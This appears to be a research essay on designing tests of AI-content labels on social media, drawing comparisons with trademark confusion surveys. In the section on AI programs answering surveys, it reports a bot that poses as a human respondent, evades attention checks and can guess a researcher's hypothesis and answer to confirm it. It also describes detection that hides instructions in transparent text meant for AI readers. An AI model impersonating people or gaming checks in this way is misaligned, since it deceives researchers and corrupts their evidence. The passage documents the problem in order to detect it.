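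The drop for correct posts is similar to the one Wang and colleagues found for their article about basic income. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. The findings therefore conflict only on false posts, but the conflict there is large, because the rise for those posts was more than three times the drop for correct posts.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts correct posts that depend on good explanation. They add that Chinese audiences tend to be more favourable to AI than Western ones. Their data offer some support for attitudes mattering. In the food posts, the notice raised the credibility of false claims by 1.42 points among people with fewer negative views of AI and by 0.69 points among those with more. But the disease posts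 showed no such pattern, and the researchers did not compare countries or measure whether participants saw machines as objective.

The difference between text and pictures is a simpler explanation for part of the conflict. A photograph is evidence that something happened in front of a camera, and an "AI-generated" label removes that evidence. A paragraph claiming that some food causes cancer is not that kind of evidence, so learning who wrote it does not change how well supported the claim is. The posts also had no username or picture, so the notice was the only information about their source. Readers may have preferred an AI source to an unknown one, and the word "detected" may have suggested that someone had checked the post.

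The choice of posts is another possible reason. Lin and Zhang ran a pretest and kept only false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 for credibility and correct posts that scored above 3.5. The false posts' ratings therefore had plenty of room to rise. A notice that only made people unsure would push low ratings up and high ratings down, towards the middle of the scale. But this can't be the only reason, because most people also found the false posts used by Höltervennhoff and colleagues implausible, and labels made those posts even less credible.

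The experiment also used only four false posts, two on each topic. For participants with average attitudes to AI, the notice raised the credibility of the false food posts by 1.05 points, which implies a rise of only about 0.4 for the disease posts. With so few posts, a peculiarity in one or two could strongly affect the result. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences between posts, but they acknowledge that this check had little power because there were so few posts.

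Research on news articles suggests that large effects in either direction are unusual. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism. Only ten examined disclosures, and most of those found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. In an experiment by Li and Yang with accurate and inaccurate articles, mentioned by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels also had no significant effect on perceived accuracy. Lin and Zhang's result for false posts is therefore an outlier and needs to be replicated, ideally with dozens of posts and in more than one country. Until then, it is a good reason to include false text in any test of labels, because a test limited to pictures could not detect the problem.

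### Real photographs that people take for AI

People also form beliefs about what AI made when there is no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, had 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. It came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI picture. Half of the participants saw a line below the picture that gave its source, either the agency and photographer or "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought AI had generated the picture.

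| Picture | Source line | Said AI had generated it | Signed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | None | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture | None | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture | AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The d′ formula works for this belief too, with "said AI" in place of "believed the claim". Without source lines, d′ is about −0.04, so people couldn't tell the pictures apart. With source lines it is 0.22, which is still poor. The question offered only "yes" and "no", so many answers were probably guesses. People also answered from memory after reading the article.

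Sign-ups hardly differed between the four groups. But people who thought AI had made the picture were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up than people who thought it was real, and they rated the site's quality lower. This held for both the real photograph and the AI picture. Among people with the same belief, the version they had seen made no systematic difference. Adena and colleagues conclude that what people believe about a picture matters more than where it came from or whether it has a label.

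The comparison doesn't establish that conclusion. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs, which they asked about only after people had decided whether to sign up. Someone who already distrusts the news may both suspect the photograph and ignore the newsletter. The belief would then result from distrust rather than cause it.

Adena and colleagues tried to solve this problem by using only the differences in belief caused by the random assignment of source lines. The AI label raised the share of people who said the picture was AI-generated by 5.8 points and the photographer's credit lowered it by 4.3, a gap of about 10 points that was unrelated to people's prior attitudes. From this gap they estimated that believing a picture is AI-generated lowers the perceived quality of the site. The estimated effect on sign-ups was also negative but too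 imprecise to be useful. The method assumes that the source lines affected people's opinion of the site only through their belief about the picture. This assumption is shaky because at least one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

In the randomised comparison, which is more reliable, people who saw the labelled AI picture rated the site's quality significantly lower than those who saw the credited photograph. The label may explain some of this difference, but we can't say how much because the two groups saw different pictures as well as different source lines.

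Suspicion of AI can also weaken a message that makes no false claim. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. In the third, 1,494 people read an appeal for climate action. One group saw only the text, another also saw a realistic AI picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, and the last saw the text and the same picture with a label saying it was "created by artificial intelligence". Everyone then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a seven-point scale.

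| What participants saw | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Unlabelled picture, taken for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Unlabelled picture, suspected of being AI or unsure | 4.3 |
| Picture with AI label | 4.6 |

Bünzli and Eppler conclude that a picture does the most damage when people suspect AI but nobody has disclosed it. This could be true, since people who discover it themselves may feel they have caught someone in a lie. But as in the newsletter experiment, the suspicious group was self-selected, and people who dislike climate appeals may be quicker to suspect the pictures in them.

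Recombining the two unlabelled categories restores the random comparison. Of the roughly 500 people shown the unlabelled picture, only 148 took it for a photograph, so the group's average was about 4.5, almost the same as the 4.6 for the labelled picture. The label therefore seems to have made little difference. The comparison is still slightly uneven, because the researchers dropped 34 people who saw the label but didn't identify the picture as AI-generated.

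## Making the test resemble real viewing

Most participants in the experiments described so far looked at a few posts on a survey page and knew questions would follow. Someone who sees the same posts on a phone is usually only half attentive and expects no questions. Trademark surveys have a similar weakness, and judges sometimes reject them for surveying the wrong people or showing products in a way no shop would.

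### The right people and a realistic shop

A court excluded a survey by the credit union Elevations in a trademark dispute, partly because its expert had questioned the wrong people. The other party was also a credit union, in a different region. According to IMS, a litigation consultancy that sells survey expertise, the survey tested the older name but questioned people in the newer company's region. When people might mistake the older company's services for the newer one's, as with FyreTV and Amazon, the right respondents are the older company's potential customers.

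In another case, respondents saw an unrealistic display. Black & Decker sued a rival toolmaker, Positec, for infringing its yellow and black trademarks, and in 2015 a jury awarded Black & Decker more than $50 million. The jury had relied heavily on a survey that showed people a photograph of boxed power tools, ten from Black & Decker and one from Positec. Of the respondents, 47% said the same company put out all of them. The judge ordered a new trial, and Uffelman, Matheson and Kilaru (2017) explain why on the law firm Finnegan's blog. The boxes carried different brand names, DeWalt and Rockwell, and the expert admitted his arrangement made people overlook this. Shops often sold both brands in the same section, but Black & Decker couldn't show that any shop had surrounded a Rockwell tool with DeWalt ones.

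Many experiments on AI labels show participants a single post on an otherwise empty page, which makes the label very noticeable. The Black & Decker photograph had the opposite fault, because it made a visible difference easy to miss.

Courts don't always require a survey to replicate the market. In *Hypnotic Hats v. Wintermantel* (2018), a New York court admitted a Squirt survey while accepting that shoppers would rarely see the two brands side by side, as Kirk Fair and colleagues report. The judge thought an Eveready survey wouldn't have suited the case either. But an expert who claims to have replicated the market needs to keep the evidence. In the credit union case, the expert justified the survey format by citing online searches in which both companies appeared. IMS's *The importance of disclosures in consumer surveys* reports that, apart from two examples, the expert had kept no record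 of the search terms, dates, search engine or results, and the court held that the missing information mattered.

### From the shop to the feed

The equivalent of a shopper is someone who might see the fake in an app she uses. Pawelczyk and colleagues followed this rule by recruiting Instagram users for an experiment on Instagram posts. A fake that circulates mainly on TikTok should be tested on TikTok users, including the older and less experienced viewers whom the European Commission asks companies to consider.

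Researchers should also give popular fakes a larger chance of being included in the test, because a few of them account for most of what people see. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million.

Respondents should see the posts on the device they normally use, with the label where the platform puts it. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the description, so a label printed across every test picture would be easier to notice than those labels are in real viewing.

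Respondents should also scroll at their own speed. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on screen for at least five seconds. That makes sense for testing a warning people have read, but someone scrolling a feed may spend less time than that on the whole post.

How often labels appear in the feed may also change how people react. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched four platforms for subjects such as floods and wars, and about 9% of the posts they found had an AI label, averaged across the platforms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labelled half of the posts shown to their main experimental group, and Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled a quarter. A rare label may stand out more, but people who see labels often may learn to look for them.

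Finally, respondents shouldn't learn too early what the test is about. The survey chapter of the National Academies manual covers what respondents knew about a survey's purpose and sponsor. An invitation to a study about deepfakes would make people inspect every picture. The invitation could instead truthfully describe a study of how people use social media, and the researchers could explain the rest at the end.

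### Volunteers and random samples

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection. The British experiment on basic income drew addresses at random. Most online surveys instead use panels of volunteers who sign up to answer questions for money. Volunteers may be younger, more practised at surveys or more comfortable with technology than the public.

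A representative sample matters less for comparing two groups than for estimating how many people are misled. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes that a volunteer sample can differ from the population and still give a similar estimate of an experiment's effect. If a panel is 10 points more sceptical than the public in both the labelled and unlabelled groups, the difference between the groups stays the same. But a claim that 8% of the public still believes a labelled fake depends directly on who answered.

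Even the difference can be wrong if the label works better on people who join panels. The German readers who noticed the note about ChatGPT tended to be more educated, so a highly educated panel would probably make such a note look more effective. One compromise, cheaper than a full probability sample, is to run the main experiment on a volunteer panel and repeat its most important comparison on a smaller random sample.

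### AI programs that answer surveys

Some survey respondents may be AI programs. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes surveys as an invented person. It typed its answers one key at a time, made plausible spelling mistakes and kept track of its earlier answers. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, it passed 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

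*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that a program can pass the checks in one survey much more easily than it can remain on a panel that verifies its members and tracks their behaviour over time. One author works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair. The paper also distinguishes programs that complete surveys from people who ask a chatbot to help with an answer.

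Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested how common the problem is. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to respondents from seven online panels. Of the 12 detection tests they tried, five caught AI programs without often accusing real people. One measured typing rhythm. Another hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads and people don't see. Failing any of the five counted as a sign of AI:

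| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from the rate among people tested in person. The figures for other panels aren't exact counts of AI programs, because they may include people who pasted text or looked up answers and could miss very good programs. A program whose designer knew all the tests in advance was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

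Participants may also use chatbots to write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected that fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk gave AI-written answers, though these rates depend on how researchers define a suspicious answer. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but some may have had innocent reasons.

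Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific respondents not to use AI and found no suspected use. This is weak evidence that the request worked, because the sample was small and the rate of suspected use was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

AI respondents could make a label look less or more effective than it is. Suppose that 30% of real people believe a fake without a label, 8% believe it with one, and AI respondents make up 20% of the sample. If the AI respondents always say the event didn't happen, the rates become 24% and 6.4%, and the label's apparent effect shrinks from 22 points to 17.6. However, Westwood found that his program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. If all the AI respondents said they believed the unlabelled fake and rejected the labelled one, the rates would be 44% and 6.4%, and the apparent effect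 would grow to 37.6 points. A control group can't remove this error, because the false answers differ between the groups.

A program that reads the page's code is unlikely to miss a small label, so it would raise the share of respondents who seem to notice the label.

Text analysis is a poor defence against AI-generated survey responses. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software for detecting machine-written text caught simple AI use but did little better than guessing when a program imitated a whole respondent. Behavioural clues improved detection, so researchers could record how respondents type in an opening question and exclude suspicious ones before assigning anyone to a group. Excluding them afterwards could make the groups less comparable, as in the Kraft case.

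### What simulated respondents can replace

Researchers can also use AI respondents deliberately to find bad questions, by having a language model play many invented people. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a draft survey about AI misinformation as 50 different people. A second model then read the reasoning behind the answers and looked for questions that the invented people had interpreted in different ways.

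One draft question asked how often respondents had come across AI content in the past month. A character who knew little about AI chose "Not sure" because she couldn't tell what was AI-made, while one who knew a lot chose "Often" because he expected to recognise it. The question therefore measured confidence in spotting AI content as well as exposure to it. The same survey included an experiment on AI labels that told some respondents the labelling system made mistakes.

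The researchers compared three ways of finding faults in the questionnaire. Four of the researchers rated each criticism from 0 to 3. Criticisms based on the simulation averaged 2.44, compared with 2.31 for a chatbot that read the questionnaire and 1.53 for six paid human testers. The difference between the two AI methods was not statistically significant, but the simulation found 49 important problems that the chatbot missed, while the chatbot found 11 that the simulation missed. This is partly because the simulation produced 82 criticisms of the questions and the chatbot only 34. Because the human pilot had only six testers, the results are better evidence for running a simulation before a pilot than for skipping the pilot.

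Using simulated people to find ambiguous questions works even if those people are unrealistic, because a question that a model can read in two ways may well confuse a person too. Using them to measure how many real people believe something is much harder. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) summarises research in which simulated samples varied less than real ones, gave the wrong size for an effect or missed differences between groups. According to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, simulated answers may help screen questions early but cannot replace human samples for estimating how common something is.

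*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* suggests giving simulated answers some weight alongside those from a small human sample. This could make estimates more precise, but only if researchers have enough human answers to check whether the simulated ones are informative.

Simulated respondents may help improve the wording of a label such as "AI-generated", but they are poor predictors of how many people will see it. Most of the German readers overlooked the note about ChatGPT or forgot it within minutes, whereas a model is given the label as part of its input and cannot scroll past it.

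Trademark specialists are similarly cautious. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, recommend simulations for trying out questions and deciding whether to commission a human survey, but not as evidence in themselves. The International Trademark Association's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) concludes that AI can assist officials who examine trademark applications, but can't fully replicate the context, perception and judgement that assessing likelihood of confusion requires.

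### How much AI content carries a label

A realistic experiment still measures only what happens when a label appears. To find out how often that is, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five connected with AI. These are the shares of posts that had an AI label, along with the share of labels that viewers could see directly:

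| Platform | Posts found with AI words | Posts found with risk words | Labels directly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 60% |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 100% |
| X | 18% | 1% | 100% |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 82% |

A low share of labeled posts could mean that a platform labels poorly or that it has less AI content. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand. They judged 177 to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes under their reading of EU law. The searches for risk words had found 43 of the deepfakes, and 14 of those 43 (33%) had a platform label.

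With only 43 posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%. True coverage may also be lower than 33%, because the researchers counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs of it. Five posts they had not classed as AI had AI labels. If platforms also tend to miss the most convincing fakes, the audit overstates the share of fakes that are labeled.

The share of AI content that platforms label can change quickly, so an audit from last year is a poor guide to what viewers see now. In an earlier test in 2026, the publication Indicator found that Instagram labelled 14% of the AI content Indicator uploaded. Rijsbosch and colleagues got 82% in September, though they used different AI tools.

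### Labels lost in reposting

A label on the original post doesn't necessarily stay with the picture when people reshare it. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their AI files, then downloaded them again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the provenance data was gone, but signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read survived. TikTok consistently added its own AI label to the file's data. The other platforms mostly didn't, although European Commission guidance on elections recommends keeping labels when people reshare content.

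*Unspectacular Feed* notes that screenshots cause a similar loss because the new image lacks the original's metadata. Words or logos inside the picture are harder to lose, though a user can crop them out. The audit found such marks in 31 of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts, but 14 of those 31 had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner.

Rijsbosch and colleagues didn't re-upload the files they downloaded, so their results show that the signals disappear but not how many reposts end up without a label. Researchers could measure this by saving labelled posts in several ways, including as screenshots, and uploading the copies to test accounts on each platform. They should use harmless pictures and delete them afterwards, as the audit did.

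### What likes and comments can tell a tester

Platforms record what people do, so engagement data should be more realistic than survey answers. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and the other by Carney, Riveros and Tully, as evidence that engagement can decline when content has an AI label. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study by Gamage and colleagues in which a label did not significantly change self-reported engagement. Its own tests, with 15 creators and 15 viewers, were too small to measure engagement. Viewers who liked a detailed disclosure didn't always trust the picture more.

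Undisclosed AI use may even attract engagement. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) used software to score how likely each of 872,469 LinkedIn posts was to be AI-written, and found that undisclosed AI writing was associated with more reactions and comments. This doesn't show that AI use caused the engagement, since people may use AI more for the kinds of post that do well anyway. But if posts lose engagement only when they are labelled, people who post AI content have a reason not to disclose it.

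That makes ordinary platform data hard to interpret. On Instagram and TikTok, creators add about 40% of the AI labels, and they may differ from creators who don't disclose their use of AI. Labelled posts could also get fewer likes because the platform shows them to fewer people. According to Instagram's records, it removed or demoted almost all the content it acted on as "synthetic media", although those records don't cover labelling.

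Random assignment solves this problem. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes studies in which researchers post, reply or advertise on live platforms, sometimes without users or the platform knowing. Researchers could publish matched AI illustrations of true events, with a label on a random half. Doing this with a convincing fake would be wrong, since strangers might believe and share it. These experiments are therefore better at measuring engagement than deception. A drop in likes isn't evidence that fewer people were misled, because someone may believe a picture of a disaster and not want to "like" it.

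### Seeing labels every day

People gradually stop responding to things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. A label that works in a ten-minute survey might have little effect after a year of daily scrolling. People might also learn what an unfamiliar icon means and use it better. Most of the experiments described here showed people the label in a single session, so they can't show which happens.

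The question is becoming more pressing because viewers are seeing more labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that newer posts were more likely than older ones to have AI labels, with a sharp rise on YouTube in the third quarter of 2026. This could reflect more AI content, better detection or more disclosure by creators.

A test of habituation would need to last several weeks. Participants could use a simulated feed for a few minutes a day, with labels on 2% of posts for one group and 20% for another. In the fourth week, these participants and a group of newcomers would all see a new labelled fake. If the label works less well on the long-term participants than on the newcomers, repeated exposure is probably the cause, because both groups have lived through the same news.

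### A workable design

A practical test can combine an experiment in a simulated feed with a separate measurement of how many real fakes have labels. *Open Platform Field Experiments* describes a web page that looks like a social media feed, in which researchers assign labels at random and record clicks, likes and shares. For the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and a range of other fakes, the procedure could be:

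1. Recruit people who use the platform in question, ask them to take part on their phones, and screen out likely AI respondents.
2. Let each person scroll through about 30 posts, of which about three have a label. Randomly assign her to see a fake with its label, the same fake without one, or a different post in its place.
3. Put the label exactly where the platform would put it, even if that means inside the description.
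4. Ask a random half of each group what happened as soon as they finish, starting with open questions.
5. Ask the other half the same questions for the first time a week later.

Splitting the groups this way avoids reminding people of the fake. If everyone answered twice, the first questions might fix the claim or the label in their memory. The delay also raises an ethical problem, since researchers can't reveal the truth until the week is over. They should use old fakes already widely known to be false, or stories about invented people, and avoid anything that could affect a vote or someone's health in the meantime.

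Suppose 30% of people believe the unlabelled fakes and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. They need about 470 people per group answering immediately and another 470 answering later. If a quarter of those due to answer later never come back, researchers need to recruit about 630 for the delayed half, which makes 1,100 per group and 3,300 across three groups. They should also compare dropout across groups, because a label that made people lose interest could distort the later answers.

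The field measurement starts with a fresh sample of posts from the same platform. At least two trained people judge whether each post is a deepfake without seeing whether it has a label, and someone else then records whether a label is visible, hidden in the description or missing. Estimating a coverage rate of about 33% to within 5 percentage points requires about 340 deepfakes. In the audit, 43 of 400 posts found with risk words were deepfakes, so at that rate the sample would need about 3,200 posts.

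Researchers should report coverage by views as well as by posts. Suppose nine labelled fakes have 160,000 views each, and one unlabelled fake has 8 million. The platform has labelled 90% of the fakes, but labelled fakes account for only 15% of the views. Because a few popular posts can dominate the result, 3,200 is a minimum, and researchers should repeat the count every few months.

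## Why confusion surveys are distrusted and how to make one credible

A platform that tested its own labels might not be believed, even if it ran the test competently and in a realistic feed, because it would have chosen the fakes, the questions and the date of publication. American judges have had similar doubts about trademark surveys for decades.

### The client chooses the design

In a trademark dispute, each side can hire an expert to design a survey and testify about the results. In the Baltimore Colts case, appeals judge Richard Posner complained about "the survey researcher's black arts". He also called survey experts "prone to bias", according to Beebe and colleagues' 2023 article on consumer uncertainty, which collects such remarks. The Indianapolis team still won with its survey, and Brown and colleagues note that the court faulted the Baltimore team for producing nothing to counter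 it.

Some surveys are crudely biased. *Trademark and Deceptive Advertising Surveys* (Diamond and Swann, 2012) describes one in which a shoe company's lawyer wrote the questionnaire and sent an employee, a part-time typist and drama student, to Washington Square Park in New York. She wore the rival's shoes, approached people who looked rich enough to buy the company's shoes, and asked whether they could identify the pair she had on.

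Careful surveys can conflict too. Snyder's Lance wanted to register "Pretzel Crisps" as a trademark for its flat pretzel crackers, and Frito-Lay objected that this was the ordinary name for such a snack. E. Deborah Jay, the expert for Snyder's Lance, ran a Teflon survey in which 55% of people called it a brand name. When Beebe and colleagues repeated her survey, 27.2% did. Results were close in the two surveys for most other snack names, such as Sun Chips, which 96% called a brand name in one survey and 97.5% in the other.

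A company can also commission a survey and never mention it in court if it dislikes the result. Brown and colleagues could count only the surveys that judges discussed, so nobody knows how many companies do this. Suppose that 12% of shoppers really are confused and a company commissions six surveys of 100 people each. By chance alone, the highest of the six results will average about 16%. The company can submit only that survey, and its result is above the 15% that some courts have accepted.

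Opponents can challenge a bad survey in court, which is the usual defence of the system, but this depends on their having the money to hire an expert, and it does nothing about surveys that a party commissions and never submits. When a survey is challenged, judges can give it less weight, or exclude it if its flaws are "serious and pervasive". In *Valador v. HTC* (2017), the court excluded an expert who was unqualified, had questioned the wrong people, had used no control group and had asked leading questions. A bad survey may also hurt the party that paid for it, because judges can take it as a sign of a weak case.

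Most tests of AI labels have no opposing party to challenge them. Some testers have a stake in the result, as MediaScience did with its AI video business. Academics who study labels rarely have a product to sell, but they may still prefer a striking result to a dull one. Some null results are published, such as Gallegos and colleagues' experiment on policy messages, but we don't know how many others went unpublished. A platform that tests a label on its own users can also keep the findings to itself.

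A reviewer could look for missing studies by comparing small experiments with large ones. The results of small experiments vary more by chance, so if researchers don't publish the disappointing ones, the published small experiments will show bigger effects than the large ones do.

### Questions that create the belief

An expert can plant an idea by asking about it, even without meaning to mislead. This was one of the objections to the Bad Spaniels survey. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, quoted one of the survey's answers and also warned of the "risk in giving uncritical or undue weight to surveys", though she didn't reject them entirely. The trial court had relied on the survey in 2018. When the case returned there after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, the court gave the survey "little weight", according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Jack Daniel’s Remand, Part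 I* (2025).

Beebe and his co-authors give a simpler example in a commentary in The Trademark Reporter (2023). They imagine an interviewer showing people an established cleaning product called Ajax and a new, unknown one called Ajar, then asking whether the same company makes both. The sensible answer is "don't know", but few people choose it and many guess instead.

Guesses can still have some value as evidence despite this example. Trademark cases depend on what shoppers are likely to assume, and a shopper who comes across Ajar on a shelf may have to guess too. The problem is a guess made only because the interviewer prompted it. Under an English rule from a 1984 case about cigarettes, a survey question must not lead people into "a field of speculation" that they would never have entered by themselves.

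Control groups are the main remedy. Diamond and Swann mention a Squirt survey in which 80% of people gave answers that counted as confusion, but so did 80% of the control group, so net confusion was zero. The control group showed that the questions were bad, but it couldn't make the survey reliable. If the questions alone make 80% of people seem confused, the survey can detect confusion caused by the disputed name only among the other 20%.

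Another remedy is to offer a "don't know" option, which commonly raises the share of people who give that answer by 20% to 25%. But it may tempt people to skip a question they could have answered, and experts can abuse this kind of option. One expert asked people whether they knew who made a product and told them to answer only if they knew the correct answer. The court thought the question was designed to produce a low response rate.

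Diamond and Swann suggest that experts choose whichever wording is worse for their client. An expert trying to prove confusion would offer "don't know" with every question, while an expert trying to disprove it would tell people only at the start that they needn't guess. The same principle would suit a platform testing its own label. For example, if strict and generous coding of written answers give different results, the platform should treat the one that makes the label look worse as its main result.

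Some researchers want to avoid questions altogether. In the same issue of The Trademark Reporter, the law professor Mark Bartholomew and four colleagues propose using brain activity to measure how similar two logos look. The brain responds less strongly to things people see repeatedly, a well-established effect, so researchers can show people one logo followed by another and measure how much the response drops. The more it drops, the more alike the logos look to the viewer. Researchers can combine the results from a group of people into an index of similarity.

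An index of similarity based on brain scans avoids leading questions and inaccurate answers, but it measures similarity, not confusion. Two logos can look alike without anyone thinking the same company owns both. Bartholomew and colleagues offer the index as an addition to surveys and leave lawmakers to decide how much similarity is too much. Whoever pays for the scans could still choose which pictures of the logos to show.

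The method would be even less useful for AI labels. Brain recordings can show that people noticed a label, as they did in Mitrevska and colleagues' experiment with portraits, but not whether someone who saw the fake picture of the Pentagon believes there was an explosion.

### Guesses counted as beliefs

In a standard survey, a person who is certain and a person who is guessing count equally as confused. To find out how many people were guessing, Beebe and colleagues added a follow-up question to all three main survey formats. They asked people how likely their answer was to be right, with options from "just guessing" through "somewhat likely" and "very likely" to "definitely".

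The Teflon survey was about Pretzel Crisps. In the Squirt survey, people saw two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, whose bottles both had a picture of lips. The Eveready survey asked wine buyers about Winebud, a wine brand whose registration Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser, had opposed.

| Survey | Answer | Gave this answer | Gave it and thought it "very likely" or "definitely" right |
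|---|---|---|---|
| Teflon, 81 people | "Pretzel Crisps" is a generic name | 63.0% | 37% |
| Teflon, 81 people | "Pretzel Crisps" is a brand name | 27.2% | 16% |
| Squirt, 102 people | The same company makes both vodkas | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Eveready, 1,034 people | Anheuser-Busch makes, approves or is connected with Winebud | 17.7% | 3.7% |

The Eveready result is the most dramatic, since 81 of the 183 people who named Anheuser-Busch or one of its brands said they were just guessing and only 2 thought their answer definitely correct. Many may have mentioned Budweiser only because "Winebud" reminded them of it.

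Beebe and colleagues also tried replacing the two questions with a single seven-point scale. On the Pretzel Crisps question, the scale classed 44.5% of people as unsure, compared with 46.9% for the two questions. A slider from 0 to 100 worked too, but researchers had to decide which scores counted as certain. Beebe and colleagues prefer the two questions, which identify people who admit to guessing.

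Beebe and colleagues propose that courts count only the top two answers, "very likely" and "definitely", because a party in a civil case has to show that something is more likely than not, and because people are more likely to act on strong beliefs. Ignoring how certain respondents are can distort a survey in either direction. In the Pretzel Crisps survey, it made the name look more generic than people thought it was. But trademark owners usually have the burden of proof and submit the surveys that help them, so Beebe and colleagues think that ignoring certainty benefits owners more often.

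The proposal is sensible, but the experiments didn't measure what people buy, and a shopper choosing a cheap bottle of wine may well act on a hunch. Beebe and colleagues reply that a trademark owner could still argue this if it explained why a real shop would strengthen a weak belief instead of dispelling it. The experiments also had no control groups, so we don't know whether confident answers contain less noise. Asking people how sure they are may make some of them less sure.

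Weak beliefs, the explanation Beebe and colleagues suspect, can't fully account for the difference between their Pretzel Crisps result and Jay's. To reach her 55%, an extra 28% of their sample would have had to answer "brand name". Only about 36% were unsure and hadn't already given that answer, so more than three-quarters of them would have had to switch to it. People who are guessing wouldn't switch so consistently in one direction. The samples probably differed in some other way, perhaps because Beebe and colleagues recruited theirs through Mechanical Turk.

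The first survey that an American court received in a trademark dispute already recorded how certain people were. It was about Coca-Cola and a rival called Chero-Cola, in a case that ended in 1921. The psychologist Richard Paynter showed people a set of brand names, then a second set, and asked them to sort the second set by whether they had seen each name before and how sure they were. He found that 28% mistook Chero-Cola for Coca-Cola, and 81.8% of those were "absolutely certain".

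Later experts dropped the practice, perhaps because their clients were mostly trademark owners with little to gain from showing doubt. In 1964 a federal court criticised General Motors for ignoring "hazy and qualified answers" in its survey about a boat called Cadillac. One person had answered "I have no idea" when asked who made the boat, and "car" when asked what else the company made. But in 1976 the appeals court in the Eveready case dismissed similar concerns, and the issue largely disappeared.

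Many experiments on AI labels, such as Clark and Lewandowsky's, improve on trademark practice by asking people to rate a claim on a scale. Others, such as Adena and colleagues', make people answer "yes" or "no".

A survey that doesn't ask how certain people are could make a label look less effective than it is. Suppose that 30% of people who see the Pentagon picture without a label say the explosion happened, 20% firmly and 10% with little confidence. With a label, 22% say so, 6% firmly and 16% with little confidence. A yes-or-no question would show a drop of 8 percentage points, although firm belief fell by 14. Another label might produce the same 8-point drop by persuading only people who were already unsure, which would leave firm belief at 20%.

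### When the law creates the belief

Vintage Brand sells clothes with logos that Penn State no longer uses. When Penn State sued, Judge Matthew Brann pointed out that buyers might think the university had approved the clothes only because they assumed the law required its approval. Yet the law protects the logos only if buyers think the university approved the clothes. Beebe and colleagues' study of disclaimers quotes his objection to this "fake-it-until-you-make-it approach".

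The process can reinforce itself. If courts ban unlicensed shirts, shoppers will mostly see licensed ones and stop checking. They then become easier to confuse, so survey results show more confusion, which gives courts a reason to ban more. Beliefs about what counts as a trademark can also spread to other products. In the 2023 article, Beebe and colleagues suggest that if the law treats the yellow of a sticky note as a trademark, people will come to expect a red sole on a shoe to be one too.

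Asking whether a company *did* get permission, instead of whether it *had to*, may not solve the problem. Jacob Jacoby objects that shoppers can't know whether it did and will have to guess. Swann thinks the wording hardly matters, because people assume using someone else's property generally needs permission and will answer accordingly. If he is right, no wording will remove the circularity.

Judge Brann's alternative was to correct the mistaken belief with a disclaimer. In the Notre Dame T-shirt experiments, a disclaimer with a box to tick corrected most people's beliefs about the shirt. The experiments didn't test whether those people would also stop assuming that other shirts need a licence.

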